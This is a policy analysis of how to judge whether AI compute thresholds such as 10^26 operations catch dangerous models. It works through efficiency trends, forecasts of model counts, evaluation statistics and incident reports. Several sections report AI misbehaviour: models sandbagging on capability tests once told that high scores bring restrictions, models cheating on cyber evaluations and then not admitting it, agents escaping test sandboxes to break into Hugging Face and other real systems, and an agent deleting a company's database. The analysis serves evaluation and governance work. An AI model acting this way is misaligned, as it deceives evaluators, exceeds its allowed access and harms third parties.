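Experiments suggest that efficiency gains depend on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient. At 3 × 10^16 it was 26 times as efficient, and extending the curves to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of the gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between parameters and data,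 both of which help more in larger runs.

If this is right, part of the measured progress comes from developers using more compute, and a rate measured on small models could understate progress near 10^26 operations. But the evidence is weak for models of that size, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above about 10^18 operations, a hundred million times below the American thresholds.

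The measured rate of progress also depends on the benchmark and the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an early study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model had fallen 44-fold. A lower accuracy target would have made progress look slower, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, while a higher one would have made it look faster, because early models might have needed enormous amounts. A regulator interested in cyberattacks needs the rate for cyberattacks at the level of skill that the law treats as dangerous, and can't simply use a rate for exam questions.

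### Frontier growth supports the opposite change

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. A developer whose largest run took 10^26 operations would use 2.5 × 10^27 two years later if it kept up with this trend. The 10^26 model would then have used a twenty-fifth of the training compute of a frontier model.

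Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold with an absolute target, meaning a fixed level of danger, because models can reach that level with less compute each year, while frontier growth is a reason to raise a threshold with a relative target, meaning the leading models, because those models use more compute each year. If efficiency improves 6x a year and frontier compute grows 5x a year, then after two years the first argument would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24, and the second would raise it to 2.5 × 10^27, which is 900 times higher. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because they assume different targets.

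Erben and colleagues favour the relative target. They advise the EU against using a compute threshold to track fixed levels of capability, because improving efficiency makes that harder every year. Peter Barnett of MIRI takes the opposite view in *The Closing Window* (2026), arguing that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. He also expects continued progress to eventually make governing by compute infeasible, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

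The 5x trend may not continue, and it doesn't hold for every developer. GPT-5 was probably an exception, and a threshold raised in step with the trend would have been more likely to miss it.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected that the total compute used by AI developers would grow about 4.1x a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, each class of models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median result, with the range containing 90% of results in brackets.

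| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is within Kumar and Manning's range, and more than 200 by 2030.

The forecasts' record so far is good but short. The 90% ranges contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build the model. They left out data from 2024, and for the end of that year the model gives 23 AI models above 10^25, close to Epoch's count of 24, although they had set the size of the year's largest model to match the real one. Epoch's 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 is also consistent with the forecast. The forecasts for 10^26 are much less tested, since only two publicly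 available models exceeded it when Kumar and Manning published in April 2025.

The counts also differ from the number of models a law would cover. They include some models that will be available only in China and others that generate images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out models that other companies have modified, and it relies on an incomplete database of notable models.

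Efficiency gains are another reason why a rising number of models above the threshold doesn't prove that it catches too many. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 in 2025. Many of the 81 models forecast to be above the threshold would therefore be far more capable than the first few to cross it, and under an absolute target a larger share of them might be dangerous.

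The forecast is better evidence for the critic if the threshold's target is defined relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning also forecast that about 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Their medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. If the target were the 15 or so nearest the frontier, more than two-thirds of that year's additions would be false positives. A critic would still need test scores to show that those models were behind in capability as well as compute.

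### Capability that doesn't appear in the count

Some apparent efficiency gains come from compute that the developer or user uses elsewhere. In distillation, much of that compute goes into training the teacher model, while inference compute is used after training. Both can improve a model's capabilities without adding to its counted training compute, as can tools such as web search or code execution.

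Distillation and longer answers also affect the catch-up rates. If a distilled model matches its teacher with a thirtieth of the compute, a researcher who counts only the student's run will record a thirtyfold gain. Scher used scores from reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the improvement he measured came from longer answers. He thinks this matters little for severe risks, because running a model on a harmful task usually costs little compared with what many bad actors can spend. One of his critics replied that the cost does matter for useful tasks at the edge of what models can do.

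The remedy depends on whether the gain comes from true efficiency or uncounted compute. If distillation explains most of it, legislators could count the teacher model's compute and keep the threshold the same. If better methods explain it, only a lower threshold would catch the smaller models. Inference compute is harder to deal with in either case, because much of it is used after the model's release. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind argue that regulators could have kept up with better pre-training by revising thresholds periodically, but that this probably won't be enough now that the way developers build models is changing too.

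Defenders of a threshold can also point to distillation, because a student model needs a teacher that already has the ability. If developers keep reaching new abilities first with their largest runs, the threshold will still catch the first dangerous model of each kind, giving regulators some warning before smaller copies appear.

### Checking a rate against open-weight models

How long that warning would last depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose training compute is more often public. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, a gap of about 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months.

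A lag doesn't give an efficiency rate unless the compute of both models is also known. If it is, the implied rate is

g = (compute of the closed model ÷ compute of the open one)^(12 ÷ lag in months).

Suppose a closed model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train and an open-weight model matches it four months later with half as much compute. This implies that efficiency is improving by 2^3, or 8x, a year, which is close to the published estimates. If the open model had taken a tenth as much, the implied rate would be 1,000x a year. Rather than progress that fast, it is more likely that the first model was wasteful, that the second learned from a stronger model, or that its developer had tuned it to the benchmarks. Even if efficiency improved 60x a year, four months should cut the compute needed by only about a factor of 4.

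The lag depends on what the testers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry (16 October 2026), puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the leading open-weight model. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private tests. If the true lag in the example were eight months, halving the compute would imply a rate of only 2.8x a year. An advocate who uses the lag to support a fast rate should therefore use private tests of the relevant ability if any exist.

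### What a claim about a trend has to show

A critic who says that efficiency has made 10^26 too high needs to identify a capability that the law treats as dangerous, a real model that has it, and a rate of efficiency improvement measured on models of roughly that size. The rate also needs an interval, because small differences compound. If a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations to gain a dangerous cyber ability, applying Ho's interval of 2x to 50x would reduce the requirement to between 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes values above and below the threshold.

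| Time since the first model | At 2x | At 10x | At 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After one year the interval includes 10^26, so the trend doesn't show whether a developer could build such a model below the threshold. After two years the whole interval is below 10^26. If the rate applies to cyber abilities at that scale, that would be reasonably good evidence that a developer could build one below the threshold, but not that anyone had.

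Someone who wants to raise a threshold also has to allow for efficiency gains, because test results go out of date while the rule is being made. Suppose tests in mid-2029 found every model up to 10^27 operations harmless, and the Under Secretary used them to justify a new threshold of 10^27 from the end of 2030. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations would by then be as capable as the largest model tested. At 6x a year, 7 × 10^25 operations would be enough, which is below the present threshold. Unless defences had improved in the meantime, the tests would not show that most of the newly exempt models were harmless.

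## Using evaluation results on models just above and below the line

Efficiency trends can suggest that a developer could build a dangerous model below a threshold, but showing that one exists requires testing it. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how far it gets. Under an absolute target, the results are the most direct evidence of whether a model belongs in the target class. But a success is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one, so evaluations better support claims that a threshold misses dangerous models than claims that it catches harmless ones.

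### One dangerous model or a whole harmless group

A critic can prove that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses dangerous models by showing that just one model was trained with fewer operations, has an ability the law treats as dangerous, and gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. Whether a lower threshold would be better also depends on how many harmless models it would cover.

A critic who says the threshold catches too many models has to prove more than one who says it catches too few. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt every model between the old line and the new one, including models that haven't been tested or even built. The critic therefore has to show that models in that range, as a group, lack the dangerous ability. One harmless model isn't enough, because a first filter is bound to catch some. The FRONTIER Act's "best calculated" test might allow a few exceptions,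 but the critic would still have to estimate how many there are.

Evaluation results can mislead when developers volunteer their models for testing, because those who expect bad results may stay away. Clean results for 10 volunteered models out of 28 are therefore weak evidence about the other 18.

### How many failed attempts it takes

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so testers usually give it the same task several times. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all of n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

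upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Effectively zero |

Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. It takes 59 straight failures to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate below 5%.

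Small samples also make it hard to rank models. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

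Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the task, but not that it is better than a model that failed all ten times. If two models with the same success rate made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would come from one model about 21% of the time. So 3 in 10 above a threshold and 0 in 10 below it don't prove that the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Partial progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

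A critic who has to clear a whole group of models is more likely to miss a dangerous one than a critic who has to clear a single model. In the invented market used earlier, 28 models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, and 2 of them are dangerous. Suppose each of the two succeeds in 10% of attempts and testers give every model ten attempts. The testers then have a 58% chance of wrongly clearing at least one of them. If they clear exactly one, they will count 27 harmless models and 1 dangerous one, and will conclude that raising the threshold is worthwhile unless a miss is more than 27 times as bad as a false positive, when the correct figure is 13.

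A 5% success rate is not obviously safe, because an attacker can try more than once. At that rate, an attacker who makes 59 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attacks may alert defenders, which makes repeated attempts harder in real life than in a simulation, but someone attacking many small targets may not care.

Cost is a weak reason to stop at ten runs when the test is automated. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 59 runs cost about $5,000 and $70. Running all 28 models 59 times each at the higher price would cost about $140,000. Building a realistic simulation costs far more, and more runs on one simulated network don't show how a model would do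 on a different one.

### Elicitation and the size of the budget

The statistics assume that testers brought out everything the model could do, but often they haven't. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR which found that, on some tasks, how testers elicited an ability mattered much more than which version of the model they used. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with tools, several attempts and a program that lets it check its own work.

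The computing budget is the easiest part of this to measure. Most tests stop a model after it has processed a set number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised that limit step by step. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. The paper also estimates that leading models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when it is 50 million.

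A failure at a small budget shows only that the model couldn't do the task within that budget. The test report should plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, a negative result is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. On cyber tasks, scores can keep rising past that point, perhaps because a model can run its code and see whether it works.

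A comparison can be unfair even if every model gets the same small token budget. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit hides more of the newer models' ability. If the models above a threshold are also the newest, the limit will make them look more like the models below it, and the threshold will seem to separate models of similar ability.

A positive finding can be less significant if no attacker could match the elicitation effort behind it. Suppose specialists needed six months and $10 million to get a dangerous result out of a small model. The result would be real, but whether it made the risk "material" would depend on how many attackers had that much skill and money.

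### Safeguards on or off

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. A model that fails a test with these safeguards on may have refused the task, so the result is evidence about the safeguards. People can sometimes get around them, and they may exist partly because the law requires them. Exempting a model because of its safeguards would be circular, since the developer could drop them once the model was exempt.

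Testers who want to measure ability turn safeguards off where they can. For closed models, they need the developer's cooperation. For open-weight models, they should assume that an attacker will remove the safeguards, because refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the parameters. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

A test with safeguards on measures how much danger the public faces from the product as sold. A legislature might consider the result when it decides which duties a covered model should have, but the result is a poor reason to take the model out of coverage.

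### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might perform differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked 12 models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. The scores also depended on the questions, and using one fixed set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

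Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models that recognise a test change their behaviour because of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. This resembles a dispute over a threshold, where a high score would keep a model under regulation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

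A developer's opponent can't dismiss a negative result just by saying that the model may have recognised the test. The objection is stronger if the model's written reasoning mentions the test, or if its scores drop when the stakes go up. Testers can respond by making the test more realistic or, if they have access to the model's internal workings, by suppressing the signals that mark a situation as a test. Hua and colleagues suppressed these signals in a model they had trained to behave differently under test, and it then behaved as it did with real users. An outside tester of a closed model would need the developer's permission to try this.

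Positive results have a different weakness, because models can cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model checked for cheating sometimes tried to solve cyber tasks by forbidden means, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the testing software for it. When asked afterwards, the models often didn't admit it. One success is enough to prove an ability only if someone has read the transcript and confirmed that the model did the task without cheating. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. If an advocate's whole case rests on one small model, the other side will probably ask for that transcript.

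### Negative results that go out of date

In April 2026, Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other simulated network, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower". AISI warned at the time that the model had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

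The rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 could easily be chance, but the first solution of "Cooling Tower" shows that the model can solve it. Anyone who had used the April result to argue that the model was harmless to industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks. A negative finding applies only to the version of the model tested, with the tools and budget the testers used. Better tools can overturn it even without further training.

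A positive finding lasts longer than a negative one, especially for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. It can become less important, though, if defenders fix the weaknesses the model exploited. Regulators who review a threshold every two years should therefore be more suspicious of old negative results than of old positive ones.

### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

AISI's July 2026 study compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. It used 70 shorter tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The tasks ranged from ones that suit a technically minded beginner to ones that need more than ten years' experience. The study also ran "The Last Ones" ten times with 100 million tokens.

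| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tasks | Level with the best models released 4 months earlier | Level with a model released 5 months earlier |
| "The Last Ones" | Level with a model released just under 7 months earlier | Below a model released 7 months earlier, which was not itself a leader |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It did no special elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

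The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for the best closed models. In tests on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

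A test of only ten attempts could have missed that single success by chance. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, and a result of 0 in 10 would have looked like evidence that no open-weight model could do the task.

The target determines what the results imply for a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests including models up to 12 months behind the best, and under that relative target GLM-5.2 belongs in the target class for cyber abilities. The case for including it is weaker under the FRONTIER Act's absolute target. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the testers say that finishing it shows a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. Someone arguing for inclusion would still have to explain how that ability leads to a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

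Neither assessment gives the models' training compute, so on their own they can't show that any threshold missed a model. If reliable records put Kimi K3 below 10^26, it would be a serious candidate for a false negative. If it is above 10^26, the American thresholds already cover it, and the results are an argument against raising them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests that let a model work alone don't measure how much it helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of such help in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google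 DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though that gap fell just short of significance.

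A developer could cite this trial to argue that a threshold covering the leading models of 2025 covered models that were harmless in biology. The trial is better evidence than any multiple-choice test because it showed that the models didn't give beginners much practical help, even though they score very well on written biology questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

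But the trial could have found no significant difference even if AI had an effect. So few people finished that the 95% interval for the main result runs from success being about a quarter as likely with AI to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

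To use a trial as proof of harmlessness, someone has to decide beforehand how much help would be too much, then show that the whole uncertainty interval is below that limit. For novices on these tasks, this trial would have met a regulator's limit of a fivefold increase, but not a limit of a twofold increase.

Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and a skilled biologist might get more from the same models. Better models have also replaced the ones they tested.

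The trial also didn't compare models on either side of a threshold. Participants could switch freely between models, so their results can't be attributed to any one model. A trial meant to test a threshold would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with models trained using compute just below the threshold, and one with models just above it. If the two AI groups did equally well, crossing the threshold would have made no difference to novices, however the AI groups compared with the internet-only group.

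### Specialised biological models

Some of the strongest evidence that compute thresholds can miss dangerous models comes from models that design or analyse proteins and genomes, which need very little compute to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calculated that RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train. That is about 270 times below even the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models, and the run would have cost about $10,000 at the time. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts the risk of such tools. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, goes further and calls compute thresholds "a poor proxy for risk".

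Low compute doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, though, and direct evidence is harder to find. The index in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 more "Amber". According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), 61.5% of the tools that an assessment of this kind classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. These ratings can help evaluators decide which tools to test, but they are expert judgements about what a tool might enable and don't show that it has materially helped anyone towards an attack.

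Laboratory work can supply firmer evidence. *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence* reports that researchers used the genome model Evo 1 to design 16 working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The purpose was medical, and such viruses don't infect people, but the result shows that the designs can work outside a computer. *From prompts to genomes* cautions that a plausible sequence isn't necessarily viable, so a critic needs experimental results as well as a model's output.

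Evo 2's developers left data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training set, and the model did poorly on tests about those viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training partly removed this weakness. An open-weight model's poor scores at release are therefore weak evidence about what it could do after its users train it further.

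Proof that a specialised model is dangerous would be a poor argument for lowering a general compute threshold. A threshold low enough to catch RoseTTAFold would also cover a very wide range of ordinary software, and the FRONTIER Act would still exclude specialised models. Such evidence better supports a separate rule for biological models, based on their capabilities or training data.

The European Commission can also designate an individual model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should do so for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. The paper notes that the Act's criteria list biological sequences as a type of input and output, and that ESM3 is among the leading models for protein design. The Commission would also have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose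 and that its abilities count as "high impact", which is contestable.

### Checking an evaluation offered as proof

The same five checks apply to any evaluation, but they ask for different things depending on the claim.

| Check | If the claim is that an uncovered model is dangerous | If the claim is that covered models are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A second team, with no stake in the outcome, repeats the success. | Someone other than the developers chooses the models and runs the tests. |
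| Baseline | The model gives attackers more than they could get from the internet or from models already available. | The testers fixed in advance the largest increase over that baseline that they would accept. |
| Sample | One model is enough, with reliable evidence of its training compute. | The tests cover every model in the range or a random selection, with enough attempts to exclude the success rate that matters. |
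| Elicitation | The report states the skill and money the success required. | Safeguards were off, the model had good tools, and its score had stopped rising with the budget. |
| Reproducibility | Others can read the transcript and rule out cheating. | The report gives the model version, date, tools and budget, so that others can repeat the test when any of them changes. |

Few tests pass every check. The novice trial's methods were strong. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The industry funding and board seat are reasons to check the work, which the published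 protocol makes possible, but not to ignore the result.

AISI doesn't sell a product, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards. Much of its test material is also private, which keeps developers from training on it but means outsiders can't repeat the tests. One solution is for two institutions to run the same private test separately. Another is to add a public test, as AISI and CAISI did with the Chrome weaknesses. A court or regulator should ask for one or the other before treating a private result as decisive.

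## What incident reports can and cannot prove

Incident reports describe what models have done outside of tests. If every report gave the training compute of the model involved, a critic could work out what share of serious incidents came from models below a threshold. One serious incident involving a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 misses dangerous models. One involving a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a good reason not to raise the threshold to 10^27. In practice, most detailed reports come from a few large developers and leave out training compute, so they rarely support either conclusion.

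### What developers have to report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the duty covers only the developer's own frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

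The official incident count can't be used to test the threshold, because the bill counts only incidents involving frontier models, which are all above the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and deception by the model to get around its developer's controls. If ten serious incidents happened in a year and six involved smaller models, the official count would be four.

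Members of the public could also send in reports, but the bill's reporting system is for critical safety incidents, so a report about a smaller model wouldn't fit. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could ignore the public's. The yearly report to Congress, due from January 2028, would cover only the incidents the Under Secretary had reviewed, in anonymised, aggregated form. California's first anonymised report is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The state's first review of its threshold is due by the same date, so the reviewers will have little time to use the report.

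Neither law requires incident reports to include training compute. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The FRONTIER Act's list is similar, but the Under Secretary could add to it by regulation.

The two laws would also count different events. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill lacks. Some reportable incidents have no bearing on a threshold. The theft of a model's parameters, for example, shows that the developer's security was poor, but not what the model can do.

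The EU's reports could be more useful to American critics, because the AI Act's reporting duty starts at 10^25 operations. If the Commission made public a serious incident involving a model between 10^25 and 10^26, that would be official evidence that the American threshold may have missed a model it should cover.

### Incidents and hours of use

Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people used each model. If 18 of the 20 serious incidents in a year involved models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but those models also accounted for most use, the count by itself would not show that they were riskier per use.

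| Invented figures | Above 10^26 | Below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 18 | 2 |
| Hours of agent work | 95 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.19 | 0.40 |

A threshold could cover the models behind 18 of 20 serious incidents even if smaller models caused twice as many incidents per hour of use. Two incidents would be too few to establish the smaller models' rate, though. Comparing rates also requires data on how much people use each model, which developers that run models on their own servers have but seldom publish. Nobody has complete usage figures for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own machines.

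Counting catastrophes is harder still because they are so rare. If they happen at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when r × t is about 3. If no model above 10^26 had caused a catastrophe in the 22 months since Grok 3's release, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 3 ÷ 1.83, or about 1.6 a year. Showing that the rate was below one a century, at the same confidence level, would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

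The first few catastrophes would also be weak evidence. Even if the first three all involved models above the threshold, the true share of catastrophes from such models could still be as low as 37%, by the same arithmetic that applies to repeated test attempts.

### Model, tool and user

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a software company that serves rental businesses. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and the tool as Cursor, a code editor.

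Opus 4.6 made the mistake, but Cursor connected it to the company's systems, whose setup let one agent reach both the database and the backups. A smaller model could have made the same mistake, perhaps more often. The entry is useful evidence about the risks of giving agents broad access, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 has a dangerous capability.

Deliberate misuse is closer to the laws' concerns, and the best-known case dates from November 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used it to automate 80–90% of a cyber espionage campaign. Claude Code can run several Anthropic models, so knowing the tool isn't enough to establish how much compute was used to train the model behind the attack. People did the rest of the work, so the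 FRONTIER Act's category for attacks without meaningful human oversight might not apply, but its category for help with cyber weapons still could.

Anthropic could find the campaign because it runs Claude itself and can monitor accounts. In another case, which the AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* dates to August 2025, Anthropic banned the accounts of people who had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private server would have no account to monitor or ban. Victims might report the attack without learning which model the attacker had used, so incident records probably wouldn't link it to a smaller or open-weight model.

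### Three incidents during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cyber evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an unreleased research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" drove most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI doesn't give the training compute for either model, and "scale" could mean parameters or compute.

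The attack is strong evidence that these models can break into real systems, because the agents found and used previously unknown weaknesses. But its implications for the threshold depend on the research model's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the model used more than 10^26 operations, the attack is an argument against raising the American thresholds. If it used fewer, the attack is the best evidence yet that those thresholds miss dangerous models.

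Training compute also explains only part of what the agents did. According to OpenAI, the agents behind the attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort and shared discoveries on an improvised message board, which pooled the computing power of separate runs. A training compute threshold counts none of this. OpenAI also expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon. That would be important to the argument that the threshold misses models, but it is a forecast, and the attack isn't evidence for it.

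OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

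Anthropic doesn't give the models' training compute or break down the 141,006 runs by model, so nobody outside the company can compare the models' incident rates. The models also used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A much smaller model might have managed the same break-ins, so they are weak evidence that more training compute brings more danger.

Even the cause of the incidents is open to dispute. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes them as a model malfunction caused by the misconfigured tests. Analysts could reasonably count the incidents against either the models or the testers. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the testers, but its own account partly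 supports blaming the models, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the unreleased model stopped.

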